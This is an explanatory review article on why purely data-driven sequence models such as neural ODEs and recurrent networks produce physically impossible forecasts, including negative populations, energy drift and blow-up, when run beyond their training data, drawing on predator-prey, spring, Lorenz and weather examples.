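# Why purely data-driven sequence models make physically impossible predictions beyond their training horizon

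## How sequence models learn to forecast motion

A sequence model is a computer model that predicts later values of a series from earlier ones. Scientists and engineers fit such models to recordings of things that move or change, such as pendulums, cars on a motorway, animal populations and the atmosphere, and then run them forward to make forecasts. Training adjusts numbers in the model called parameters, often many thousands of them, until the predictions lie close to the recording. A purely data-driven model is fitted only to the recording and has no equation, conservation law or physical limit built in.

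A sequence model can closely fit the recording it was trained on and still make physically impossible forecasts, such as a negative number of foxes or an unpushed pendulum that swings a little higher each time. Researchers have proposed several explanations, all of which rest on a few ideas from mechanics and machine learning.

### A mass on a spring

Take a mass that slides without friction on the end of a spring. Its position x does not settle what it will do next, because at the same point it may be moving left or right. Position and velocity together do settle it. The pair (x, v) is therefore the state of the system, the set of quantities that fixes what the system does next. In units where the mass and the stiffness of the spring both equal 1, the motion obeys

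dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −x.

The right-hand sides give a rate of change for every possible state. They define a vector field, which assigns an arrow to each point of the plane with axes x and v. A trajectory is the path the state traces as it follows the arrows. For the spring, every trajectory is a circle around the point of rest, and the state takes 2π time units to complete a circle of any size.

The circles reflect a conservation law. The energy of the spring and mass is E = ½v² + ½x², and along the motion it changes at the rate v·(−x) + x·v, which is zero. A quantity that stays constant along the true motion is called an invariant, and it limits the motion. For example, a mass released at rest from x = 1 always has E = ½, so it never gets further than 1 from the centre and never moves faster than 1.

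### Predators and prey

The Lotka-Volterra model, which dates from the 1920s, describes two species instead of one moving body. Let x be the density of the prey and y that of the predators. Prey multiply at a rate a and die in proportion to their encounters with predators, while predators die at a rate c and multiply in proportion to the same encounters:

dx/dt = ax − bxy,  dy/dt = d·xy − cy.

Much of the work on neural forecasting uses this system as a test, often with a = 1.5, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 1. With these values, the populations stay constant if they start at x = c/d = 3 and y = a/b = 1.5. From any other start with both species present, they follow a closed orbit. The prey increase, then the predators increase, the prey collapse, the predators starve, and the cycle repeats from exactly the same numbers.

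Here too there is an invariant, less familiar than energy but with the same role:

H = d·x − c ln x + b·y − a ln y.

With the values above, the rate of change of H along the motion is (x − 3)(1.5 − y) + (y − 1.5)(x − 3). The two terms cancel, so H stays constant. Each value of H above its minimum corresponds to one orbit. The orbit starting at (1, 1) has H = 2, and solving for its extremes shows that in every cycle the prey range between about 0.95 and 6.9 and the predators between about 0.26 and 4.6. No orbit can reach or cross the axes, because the logarithms diverge as a population approaches zero.

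Unlike the spring's circles, these orbits differ in period. Small ones near the equilibrium take about 2.96 time units (2π/√(ac)), and wider ones take longer. Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026) point out in *MPINeuralODE* that the orbits are also neutrally stable, meaning that nothing in the true dynamics pulls a displaced state back to its original orbit. A small forecast error therefore does not die away by itself, which makes this system a demanding test.

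### Training loss and training horizon

The training loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the recorded data. It is usually the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded states, averaged over all recorded times. An optimiser works out how the loss would change with each parameter, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The loss has no term for energy, H or the sign of a population, so where the record has 0.1 predators, predictions of −0.1 and 0.3 add the same amount to it.

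The training horizon is the longest stretch of time over which a model's predictions are compared with data during training. It can be much shorter than the recording. Fronk and Petzold (2022), in *Interpretable Polynomial Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, simulated the predator-prey model from the starting state (1, 1) at 200 times between t = 0 and t = 10. They then split the series into 199 pairs of consecutive points, so training never required predictions more than about 0.05 time units ahead. Other researchers run the model across the whole recording and score all of its predictions, which makes the horizon as long as the recording.

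The horizon can also grow during training. In *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations*, Persson, Fabrini and colleagues (2026) fit the model on several short windows that together span the record, then gradually merge the windows into one. They start with short windows because long trajectories are harder to fit.

### Ways of producing a forecast

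The most direct way to forecast motion is to fit a curve to it. The network takes the clock time t as input and outputs the state at that time; for the spring, it would have to reproduce a cosine. *Learning Deep Time-index Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2022) contrasts these time-index models with historical-value models, which take past observations as input. A time-index model does not use new observations when it forecasts. Every input past the end of the record is also larger than any input in training, and plain deep networks extrapolate poorly in this setup.

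Most sequence models instead learn a one-step map, a function from recent values to the next value. To forecast further, one feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observation and repeats the process. The resulting forecast is called a rollout. Any error in a prediction becomes part of the next input.

How much of the past the map needs depends on the measurements. If the record holds both position and velocity of the mass on the spring, the latest state is enough, and the correct map simply turns the (x, v) plane through a fixed angle. If it holds positions only, two of them are needed. With a time h between measurements, the exact rule is

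next position = 2 cos(h) × (latest position) − (position before that).

For more complicated systems, a model may use a longer window of past values, as a transformer does, or keep a running summary that it updates with each new value, as a recurrent network does.

A linear model with two well-chosen weights could thus forecast the spring indefinitely, but training may not find those weights. *Working with Sequences*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example using 1,000 steps of a sine wave with random noise added. A linear model learns to predict each value from the previous four, using the first 600 steps, just under one period, for training. Its one-step-ahead predictions follow the wave well even after step 600, with a mean squared error of about 0.05, of which 0.04 is noise that no model could predict. In a rollout, the same model misses the oscillation and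 drifts towards a constant. All four weights are close to one quarter, so the model is roughly averaging its inputs. Averaging reduces noise and gives a low error one step ahead, but a model that repeatedly averages its own output can do little more than stay near a constant value.

One response is unrolled training, in which the model runs for several steps on its own output and the loss covers all of those steps. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) describes it alongside one-step training. Unrolling lengthens the training horizon, but the optimiser must then trace each parameter's effect back through the entire chain of predictions.

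A neural ODE learns the rate of change at each state instead of the step to the next state. An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, such as those in the two pairs above. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) starts from a common type of network in which each layer adds a small correction to its input. This resembles the crudest way to solve a differential equation numerically, and as the corrections become smaller and more numerous, the sequence of layers approaches continuous motion. In a neural ODE, the network supplies the vector field, dz/dt = f(z), where z is the state, and a standard numerical solver integrates it from a given start. For the predator-prey model, the network takes in two populations and returns their rates of change. Yang and colleagues use a network with about 67,000 parameters in place of a formula with four.

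The method handles measurements at irregular times well because the solver can stop at any time. If the learned field depends only on the state, a single state determines the whole trajectory. The forecast can then be extended, as Chen and colleagues write, "arbitrarily far forwards or backwards in time", and nothing in the solver limits it to the training horizon. Modern solvers keep numerical error within a chosen tolerance, which ensures that the forecast follows the learned field closely but not that the field is correct.

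A variant, the latent ODE, integrates a hidden state, which one network infers from the observations and another translates back into observable quantities. *Path-minimizing Latent ODEs for improved extrapolation and inference* (2024) tested a plain latent ODE on predator-prey systems whose constants varied between trajectories. The model reconstructed the trajectories well up to t = 25, where its input data ended, but its errors grew at later times. When all four constants were 25% outside their training ranges, its performance fell sharply, most of all after t = 25.

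Finally, a model may output a whole block of future values at once. Köhler describes models by how many past states they take in, how many future states they output, and how many time steps they skip in between. The ordinary one-step map takes in one state, outputs one and skips none. Within a block, the model doesn't use its earlier predictions as input. A forecast longer than the block still does, which makes it a rollout with longer steps.

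### What "purely data-driven" excludes

A model is purely data-driven if its only information about the governing law comes from examples, even when a simulator that solves the exact equations generates those examples, as in most of the work above. A neural ODE does assume that the state changes continuously and that its present value determines its rate of change, but these assumptions do not rule out any particular speed, energy or population.

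A purely data-driven model includes no known terms of the equations and no constraints. A hard constraint is a physical condition that the model's form guarantees, as when its output formula cannot give a negative number. A soft constraint only adds a penalty to the training loss when a prediction violates the condition. Models that keep the known part of an equation and use a network to learn the rest are called universal differential equations. In the predator-prey case, such a hybrid might keep the terms for prey growth and predator death and learn only the effect of interactions between the two species.

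In *Scientific machine learning in ecological systems*, Devgupta, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) compared this hybrid with a neural ODE on a predator-prey series of 10 time units (with somewhat different constants), training both on progressively shorter initial portions of the series. The neural ODE forecast the remainder very well when trained on 50% of the series and slightly less well at 40%. It failed completely at 35%, where the hybrid still forecast accurately. The hybrid failed at 30%. The known terms may not explain all of the difference, because the two models also had different activation functions and optimisers, and the neural ODE had about ten times as many parameters.

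Including known terms in a model does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Persson and colleagues fitted a similar hybrid to the first half of a noisy predator-prey series, starting from 100 random initial settings. With a common pair of optimisers, the median squared error was 0.0053 on the first half and 1.52 on the second. They attribute this failure to overfitting the noise. Their own training method fitted the first half less closely, with an error of 0.010, but its error on the second half was only 0.0148. A neural ODE with no known terms had an error of 0.0126 on the second half of its series.

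A close fit to the training data is a poor guide to how well a model will forecast. Yang and colleagues trained a neural ODE on a predator-prey model, and it reproduced its training orbits accurately over 30 time units. When it was started from other populations and run for the same length of time, its forecasts spiralled, although the true orbits are closed. Some forecasts also crossed the axes, which means they predicted negative numbers of animals. Running a model past the end of its training data does not always make it inaccurate. The neural ODE that Fronk and Petzold trained on data up to t = 10 still followed its orbit at t = 40, but a network of the same design, trained on a damped oscillation up to t = 25, lost the trajectory about 15 time units later. Both had looked sound within their training horizons.

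## What makes a forecast physically impossible rather than merely wrong

A forecast is physically impossible if it breaks a condition that holds for every motion of the real system. It is merely wrong if it meets all such conditions but the system did something else. These conditions have to be weaker than the full equations of motion. A mass on a spring can move in only one way from a given starting position and velocity, so if a forecast had to satisfy those equations exactly, every error would count as physically impossible.

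### Four kinds of condition and how to check them

The simplest condition is a bound, a value that a quantity cannot pass. One can check it by finding the most extreme value in the forecast and counting how many values lie beyond the limit. For populations the limit is zero, and a neural ODE can also be checked before it is used to forecast. *Structure-Preserving Neural ODEs via Nonstandard Finite Difference Discretization* (Zinihi, Ehrhardt and Sidi Ammi, 2026) gives the condition under which quantities that start non-negative stay non-negative: whenever a quantity equals zero, its rate of change must be zero or positive. The Lotka-Volterra equations meet this condition because each population is a factor in its own rate of change, so the rate is zero when the population is zero. A network trained on orbits of that system has seen no data where either population is zero, and its training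 does not ensure that it meets the condition.

For a car, the limit comes from tyre grip. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) gives the highest feasible speed on a bend as √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravitational acceleration and R is the radius. With μ = 0.8 and a radius of 50 metres, that is about 20 m/s. The same grip limits acceleration in any direction to μg, or 7.8 m/s².

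The acceleration limit is hard to check because many traffic models output only positions. If the positions are 0.1 seconds apart and each has an independent error of 5 centimetres, an acceleration computed from three successive positions has a typical error of 12 m/s², which is more than the limit itself. For this reason, *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) checks only the curvature of the path, and counts a path as infeasible if its turning radius is less than 3 metres. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) uses a similar curvature limit and adds a limit of 1 metre per second on sideways speed, after making sure that none of its recorded trajectories broke either limit. Other recorded traffic data does contain infeasible steps, according to *TPK* (2025), which argues that networks probably learn to copy them. So if a model breaks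 a limit only as often as its training data does, extrapolation is not the cause.

Other conditions link one predicted quantity to another. If a model outputs both position and velocity, the velocity must be the rate of change of the position. The change in position from the step before to the step after, divided by the time between them, should therefore be close to the predicted velocity. Even the spring's exact motion gives a mismatch of 0.17% of the velocity for steps of 0.1 time units, so the model's mismatch should be compared with the mismatch in the recorded data. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) applies this kind of test to the atmosphere. Away from the equator, the pressure field nearly determines the large-scale winds, so a forecast of a deep low-pressure system without winds circling it would fail. Similarly, the thickness of a layer of air depends on its temperature. The framework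 measures how far a model's output departs from each balance and compares that with the departure in reference data.

Checking an invariant means computing it at every time step and reporting the largest departure from its starting value. This works for the spring's energy and for H in the predator-prey model, though H is undefined once a population turns negative because it contains logarithms of the populations. Friction can only reduce the energy of an unpushed pendulum, so any rise in that energy is a violation.

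Some conditions apply only to long stretches of motion. Many systems settle onto an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then never leave, and they visit each part of it with a fixed frequency. *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) compares how often the true and predicted trajectories visit each region, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and how much of their variation is fast or slow, using the Hellinger distance between their frequency spectra. A single predicted state cannot fail these checks, which need a long rollout or a large set of short ones.

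### Wrong but possible

The Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of convection, shows how a good model can soon predict the wrong state. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) solves the equations from the starting states (20, 1, 10) and (20.1, 1, 10). The two solutions stay together briefly and then separate completely. The system is chaotic, so small differences grow exponentially on average. The growth rate, called the largest Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.9 here, which means a small error grows a thousandfold in about 7.7 time units. Even a model with exactly the right equations would lose track of the state unless its starting measurement were perfect. Yet both solutions stay on the same attractor and have the same long-run statistics, so if one is the true path and the other a wrong forecast, every state in the forecast is still possible.

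A forecast can also be badly wrong but physically possible in a system that isn't chaotic. In the predator-prey model, wider orbits take longer, so a forecast that starts with slightly wrong populations may follow a true orbit whose period is 2% too long. After 25 cycles, it is half a cycle behind and predicts plenty of prey when there are few. A forecast that continues the usual cycles through a population collapse is also possible but wrong.

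Mean squared error does not distinguish merely wrong forecasts from physically impossible ones, and it can give the impossible forecast a better score. Suppose a mass on a frictionless spring is released at rest from x = 1. In suitable units, its position and velocity trace a circle of radius 1. A forecast with the right motion but half a cycle out of step is always on the opposite side of the circle, at a distance of 2, so its squared error is 4. Another forecast puts the mass at rest in the centre from the first step onwards. Its squared error is only 1, even though all the energy has vanished, which is impossible without friction.

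Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Let the true quantity have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the forecast have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ.

A forecast that varies as much as the real quantity has σ = 1 and an error of 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The lowest error, 1 − ρ², comes from setting σ = ρ, which means predicting smaller swings than occur. If the correlation is 0.5, the realistic forecast has an error of 1 and the damped one 0.75. Once nothing is predictable, the realistic forecast has an error of 2, while a constant forecast of the average has an error of 1. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized once for missing the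 real storm and again for predicting one that didn't occur, so a forecast with no storm has a lower error.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) notes that the average of all futures consistent with the present gets the best possible score. That average is often not a possible future. For example, if it is completely unknown where a mass on a spring is in its cycle, the average over all possibilities is a mass at rest in the centre. For the same reason, *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) says that a weather model with a realistic climate should eventually have a root-mean-square error √2 times that of predicting the average.

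A model with a small error on test data can still make unrealistic long forecasts. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a neural ODE on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system. Its vector field had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, yet its long rollout followed a path unlike almost any true trajectory. They measured the mismatch in long-run statistics by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 18.97 for this model. It was only 0.68 for a network of the same type with a comparable vector field error, because that network's training also matched the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. With a different architecture, the distances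 were smaller, at 1.36 without Jacobian matching and 0.14 with it.

Zinihi and colleagues also found that forecast error can fail to reveal physically impossible predictions, in their case in a model of an epidemic. The true system divides a population of total size 1 into susceptible, infected and recovered people. They compared an ordinary neural ODE with a version whose form rules out negative numbers of susceptible or infected people. On held-out data, the two models had similar root-mean-square errors for these groups, 0.0174 for the ordinary model and 0.0145 for the constrained one. But the ordinary model predicted a negative number of infected people at 37 time steps, and its total population was wrong by as much as 2.9.

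The second of those failures is partly a result of the experiment's design. The training data contained no values for the recovered group, so the loss did not constrain that part of the forecast, which reached 3.96 in a population of 1. The negative values were small, at most 0.025 below zero. Hardly anyone is infected near the end of an epidemic, so an ordinary error can push the forecast below zero. A negative forecast is therefore impossible, but its error may still be small.

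A small violation can also grow into a large one. In *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics*, White, Büttner and colleagues (2024) simulated a 14-node power grid recovering from disturbances and trained models on 100 runs of 10 seconds each. In the simulated grid, each consumer draws a fixed amount of power. A plain neural ODE and a version constrained to keep that power fixed had similar errors in the predicted voltages, but the plain model violated the constraint by several orders of magnitude more. In its 500-second rollouts, the predicted power at some consumers drifted until it changed sign, meaning that they were supplying electricity to the grid instead of drawing it.

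### The forms that failure takes

The most dramatic form of impossible forecast is blow-up, in which predicted values grow without bound. A forecast may also freeze at a constant or continue as a straight line. In false damping and false growth, the system keeps oscillating, but its swings shrink or widen without a physical cause. A forecast may also look reasonable except that it crosses a physical limit.

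One form of failure can turn into another. A straight line that slopes downwards will eventually predict a negative population, and false growth that never stops becomes a blow-up. The same model can also fail in different ways from different starting conditions. White and colleagues trained a neural ODE on a particle that circles a centre of attraction without friction, on an orbit that slowly rotates. Some forecasts lost energy and spiralled inwards. Others mainly got the rotation of the orbit wrong, an error that by itself breaks no conservation law. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares the kinetic energy of the atmosphere predicted by weather models with its starting value. Most models trained on mean squared error lose energy, while one trained with a loss that scores a whole set of forecasts together gains it.

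*Path-minimizing Latent ODEs for improved extrapolation and inference* contains examples of freezing and of what looks like runaway growth. The paper uses 22,000 simulated predator-prey series with varying constants and starting populations. Each has 150 noisy measurements at irregular times and ends between t = 25 and t = 30. The paper trains latent ODEs with two kinds of recurrent encoder, ODE-RNN and ODE-GRU, and a variant called HBNODE, designed to make training on long series more stable. It then tests the models up to t = 25 and up to t = 50.

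| Model | Mean squared error, t = 25 | Mean squared error, t = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN | 13.96 | 27.87 |
| ODE-RNN with path penalty | 5.19 | 12.51 |
| ODE-GRU | 16.16 | 17.49 |
| ODE-GRU with path penalty | 12.18 | 13.06 |
| HBNODE | 2.85 | 440.6 |

HBNODE had by far the lowest error within the training range and by far the highest beyond it. The paper does not explain how it scales these errors, but after a 155-fold increase, HBNODE's forecasts must have moved far from the bounded cycle that the true populations follow, because a forecast frozen near that cycle can only be wrong by a limited amount. HBNODE had a different training schedule, so the comparison is not quite even.

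The plain latent ODE produced the frozen forecasts when it was tested with constants outside the training ranges. After t = 25, its predictions were "almost straight extensions" of the earlier curves, although the true populations keep cycling. However, the test combined unfamiliar constants with later times, and the paper reports no straight lines for familiar constants.

They added a penalty on the length of the hidden state's path, measured relative to the spread between different systems so that the model cannot satisfy it by shrinking everything to a point. This encourages the model to store in its hidden state what stays fixed along a trajectory, such as the system's constants. With the penalty, the forecasts continued to cycle well past t = 25, even for unfamiliar constants. The ODE-RNN's error still grew by a factor of 2.4 between the two test times, compared with 2.0 without the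 penalty. So the penalty made the model more accurate at all times but did not slow the relative growth of its error. These averages do not show that the forecasts kept cycling with the penalty and went straight without it.

The same study has a clearer case of false growth, in a damped oscillator. The ODE-GRU was trained on series that ended by t = 20, and its error rose from 5.48 at t = 20 to 6,632 at t = 90. The true motion has nearly died away by then, so an error that large must come from the predicted values. With the path penalty, the error rose from 0.83 to 1.60.

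### Plausible paths with the wrong distribution

In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call physical misgeneralization, which can't be detected by checking a single forecast. Each generated path looks plausible, but across many paths a physical quantity such as distance or energy has the wrong distribution. Most of their experiments use diffusion models, which generate a whole trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

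In one experiment, the training data were paths through a simple maze, chosen so that their lengths were spread evenly between 3.80 and 4.65. The trained model produced recognisable paths that were too long on average. In another, the data were double-pendulum motions with energies spread evenly between 5 and 40, and the model was given only the two angles. Its motions had too much energy. The total variation between the generated and intended distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make them match, was 0.36 to 0.43 for the maze and 0.14 to 0.16 for the pendulum over three training runs. For the training data, it was about 0.04 in both experiments.

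Both shifts are upward because small detours lengthen a path whichever way they go, and random errors in velocity raise energy on average, since energy depends on the square of velocity. Computing velocity from positions also magnifies small errors. The pendulum's angles are 0.01 time units apart, so if each has an independent error of 0.01 radians, the computed angular velocity has a typical error of 0.7 radians per time unit. Errors of 0.01 radians barely affect the training loss, but they clearly affect the computed energy.

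To predict the shift, Nishi and colleagues built a "data deviation kernel", a rule for making the kind of small errors that a type of model tends to make. For diffusion models, the rule replaces short pieces of a training trajectory with similar pieces from other trajectories, and adds random noise where the replacements vary too little. They then measured the length or energy of the altered trajectory, and repeated this over the data to get the probability that a trajectory with one value would end up with another.

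The distribution shifts when these exchanges are unequal. Suppose half the paths are short and half are long. If the errors make 20% of the short paths measure as long, but only 5% of the long paths measure as short, the measured share of long paths rises from 50% to 57.5%. If the two rates were equal, the errors would cancel out in the distribution, however large they were.

The kernel predicted the trained models' distributions fairly well. The total variation between prediction and model was 0.11 to 0.18 for the maze and about 0.05 for the pendulum, roughly a third of the mismatch to be explained in each case. The prediction was not fully independent, because the strength of the errors was set to match the trained model's overall error. The paper's own checks also suggest that small detours may not fully explain the mismatch in the maze. The generated paths visited only 15% of the free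 cells, against 73% for the data, so the model had also lost much of the variety in its training set.

Several simpler explanations were tested on the tent map, a one-line formula that generates a sequence from a single constant. The model's sequences had the wrong distribution of that constant, with a total variation distance of 0.186 from the correct one. Training for three times as long reduced this only to 0.178, and a wider network gave 0.190. A transformer that predicts one value at a time did worse, at 0.368. Restricting the constant to low values, where the sequences quickly die away, reduced the mismatch to 0.078, which fits the idea that the mismatch depends on how small errors affect the measured quantity.

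The most effective remedy gave the model new coordinates, arranged so that errors would move equal amounts of probability in each direction, and the mismatch fell below 0.03 for both the maze and the pendulum. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it first appears, because in the maze the method turns each generated set of coordinates back into a path by picking a stored training trajectory. These trajectories have no small detours by construction, so the method removes the detours whether or not they caused the original shift.

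None of these experiments involved extrapolation. The models generated sequences of the same length as those they trained on, from the same range of conditions, and still got a physical quantity wrong, so this kind of failure can occur within the training horizon. But the experiments do not explain why errors would grow with time. A diffusion model produces the whole path at once and never feeds its predictions back as input. On the tent map, doubling the length of the training and generated sequences raised the mismatch only from 0.186 to 0.197, far less than HBNODE's 155-fold increase. The transformer does feed its output back, but it differs from the diffusion model in too many other ways to show that feedback caused its higher score. The experiments do show that a researcher has to measure the excess energy within the training horizon before attributing an excess at t = 50 to extrapolation.

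## When a longer forecast leaves the range of the training data

A forecast that continues past the end of the training record reaches times that the record does not contain, but it may still involve nothing new to the model. That depends on the model's inputs and on whether the rule linking them to what happens next still holds. A forecast can leave the training data in four ways:

- The clock time lies outside the record.
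- The system enters a state that no training trajectory visited.
- A constant of the system, such as the stiffness of a spring, has a new value.
- An outside influence on the system, such as a push or the weather, changes.

### The four cases on a spring

If the frictionless spring from earlier is released at rest from x = 1, its position is cos t. In this example, the record runs from t = 0 to t = 10, about one and a half cycles, and the forecast is for t = 100.

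A network that takes time as its input and is trained on data up to t = 10 has to extrapolate to predict t = 100. Many functions match cos t up to t = 10 and differ from it afterwards, and they all have the same training loss. A longer record doesn't solve this, because the forecast always starts where the record ends. Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, conclude that such networks cannot be used for forecasting, even if they are trained to satisfy a known differential equation.

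A neural ODE that has learned the spring's vector field is better placed to forecast the motion. At t = 100, the mass has position 0.86 and velocity 0.51. It had the same position and velocity at t = 5.75, fifteen cycles earlier, so the record already shows how the mass moves from that state. If the record had stopped at t = 3, it would show the mass moving only to the left, and the model would have no data on how it moves to the right.

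Even a full cycle covers very little of the plane. The visited region, the part of the space of states that the training trajectories pass through, is a single circle. The vector field

dx/dt = v + g·(x² + v² − 1),  dv/dt = −x + h·(x² + v² − 1)

fits the record perfectly whatever functions g and h are, because the added terms vanish on the circle. The record therefore gives no information about a mass released from x = 2, or about a forecast that a small error has pushed off the circle.

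A new stiffness causes a different problem. With a stiffness of 4 instead of 1, the mass at x = 1 accelerates towards the centre four times as fast. A neural ODE that receives only position and velocity predicts only one acceleration for each state, so it cannot be right for both springs, even at states it has seen many times. A model that receives several past positions can do better, because three positions are normally enough to work out the stiffness. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are measured a time h apart, then (x₁ + x₃)/x₂ = 2 cos(h√k), where k is the stiffness. However, the model has only learned how to use this information for the stiffnesses in its training data.

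Finally, suppose someone pushes the mass with a force F(t). Its acceleration becomes −x + F(t), and position and velocity alone no longer determine what happens next. A model that doesn't receive F as an input can't detect a change in the force until it affects new measurements. Even if the model receives F, the values may fall outside the range it was trained on.

### New values at the same forecast length

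Wang and colleagues studied unfamiliar system states and constants without lengthening the forecasts. They had found that a model built on epidemic equations predicted COVID-19 infections in US states better than six neural networks. Its mean absolute error was 818 for one week in July 2020, against 4,155 for the best network, but only slightly lower for a week in August, at 514 against 559. The researchers suspected that the networks did badly because the test data differed from the training data, and they tested this on simulated systems.

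The simplest test used 2,000 sine waves with various frequencies and phases. Each network received 30 steps of a wave and predicted the next 30. A model built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, had a root-mean-square error of 0.012 on new waves of the same kind and 1.242 on the same test waves shifted up by 1. A transformer, a neural ODE and a fully connected network had errors between 0.009 and 0.016 on the unshifted waves, and 1.088, 1.214 and 1.554 respectively on the shifted ones. All four networks did worse on the shifted waves than a forecast that simply continued the original wave, which would be off by 1 at every step and so have a root-mean-square error of 1.

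However, the shift changes both the range of values and the point about which the wave oscillates, and the pull of a spring depends on the distance from that point. Suppose a model has learned the exact rule for the unshifted waves, which is the spring's rule for the next position, adjusted to each wave's frequency. Applied to a shifted wave, this rule makes the extra 1 oscillate between about 1 and −1, as if it were part of the swing. The resulting error is roughly 1 − cos φ, where φ is the phase since the start of the forecast, and its root mean square over whole cycles is √1.5, or 1.22. A model that had learned its training waves perfectly could therefore score about as badly as the LSTM model did. The networks could not handle a new centre of oscillation, but they may still have learned the law behind the waves they were trained on.

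To test networks on unfamiliar constants and starting values, Wang and colleagues simulated 6,000 series for each of three systems: a Lotka-Volterra model of four competing species, the FitzHugh-Nagumo model of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and an epidemic model. The Lotka-Volterra model is related to the predator-prey model and gives each species a carrying capacity, the population it would reach alone. They trained the networks on one range of values and tested them on both that range and a neighbouring one. They also rescaled the series so that the training and test data covered the same range.

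The table gives the root-mean-square errors inside and outside the training range for two of the networks and for AutoODE, a method that uses the known equations.

| What changed (training range → new range) | LSTM | Neural ODE | AutoODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species: carrying capacity (0–250 → 250–300) | 0.050 → 0.215 | 0.091 → 0.196 | 0.057 → 0.054 |
| Species: starting populations (30–200 → 0–30) | 0.028 → 0.119 | 0.050 → 0.127 | 0.018 → 0.028 |
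| Nerve cell: speed constant (1.5–5 → 0.5–1.5) | 0.093 → 0.738 | 0.163 → 0.689 | 0.059 → 0.058 |
| Nerve cell: starting voltage (2–10 → 0–2) | 0.079 → 0.152 | 0.124 → 0.371 | 0.066 → 0.069 |
| Epidemic: transmission rate (0.45–0.9 → 0.3–0.45) | 1.12 → 4.14 | 1.25 → 3.27 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Epidemic: people infected at the start (30–100 → 10–30) | 2.58 → 7.89 | 2.01 → 5.82 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

Across all four networks and six tests, the error grew by a factor of 1.9 to 7.9. AutoODE's error hardly changed, except for the species' starting populations, where it rose by about half.

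AutoODE starts from the correct equations with unknown constants. It solves them numerically, adjusting the constants and any unmeasured starting values until the solution matches the known part of a series. It then continues the solution to make the forecast. Its steady error suggests that the series in the new ranges are not inherently much harder to forecast. But AutoODE is fitted afresh to every test series, so it has no training range to leave, while each network has to handle all the series with the same parameters. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of knowing the equations with the benefit of fitting each series separately.

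These experiments show that networks can fail on new values even when they forecast no further ahead than they did in training. The errors are averages, so we can't tell from them whether any forecast was physically impossible.

### Why some long forecasts succeed

The spring example suggests that a neural ODE should be able to forecast a repeating motion once its training record covers a full cycle. Ko, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery*, tested the effect of record length using the predator-prey model. They trained neural ODEs on noisy records that ended at t = 3.1, 6.1 or 9.1, then ran each one past the end of its record for the same length of time.

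With the shortest record, all the models fitted the data but failed to continue the cycle. With the longer records, two of the three training methods gave accurate forecasts. The researchers link this to the data covering a full period, but that condition is slightly too strict. The period is about 7.6 for the constants and starting populations they used, so the middle record covers only about four-fifths of a cycle. The same two methods still forecast well from it.

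The third method, ordinary gradient descent, got worse as the record grew longer, even though a longer record covers more of the cycle. Over a long trajectory, a small change in a parameter can greatly change the later states. The loss then has steep cliffs and flat areas, which make good parameters hard to find. One of the successful methods, multiple shooting, avoids this by fitting short segments and penalising gaps between them. The other, homotopy training, adds a term to the model's equation that pulls its trajectory towards the data, then gradually removes the term. With either method, small networks matched the accuracy of a larger one trained by gradient descent, so the small networks had enough capacity.

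Strauss (2020), in *Augmenting Neural Differential Equations to Model Unknown Dynamical Systems*, trained a neural ODE on short stretches of predator-prey data from many starting populations. In his plots, it followed the true populations closely for longer than the training stretches and from a new starting point. An earlier network of the same design, trained by Rackauckas and colleagues, had extrapolated poorly. Strauss tentatively found that small changes in the number of measurements or the time span had little effect on extrapolation, while training on batches from many starting points made a very large difference. Long unbroken series gave worse results than the same kind of data cut into short pieces. Many starting points both widen the range of populations in the training data and make the fitting easier, and Strauss also used more data than Rackauckas and colleagues, so it is unclear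 how much each of these contributed.

Strauss also tried a system with three species, in which bears eat both wolves and rabbits, but left the bears out of the data. The same numbers of wolves and rabbits can then have different futures, depending on the number of bears, so a vector field with only two variables cannot be right. He gave the model a third variable and used a second network to infer its starting value from the first ten measurements of the wolves and rabbits. The forecasts for these two species again matched the true populations over a longer period. The third variable did not follow the number of bears, but it evidently carried enough information to replace the missing data.

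Repeated states don't help if the model relies on time itself. In *Neural ODE Processes*, Norcliffe, Bodnar and colleagues (2021) combined a neural ODE with a network that summarises the available observations. The model's vector field takes both the time and the hidden state as inputs. They trained the model on 16-frame image sequences in which a handwritten 3 makes one full turn. In one version, every digit started at the same angle and turned at the same speed. The model reproduced the 16 frames but failed on the next five, even though the digit was just repeating the same turn.

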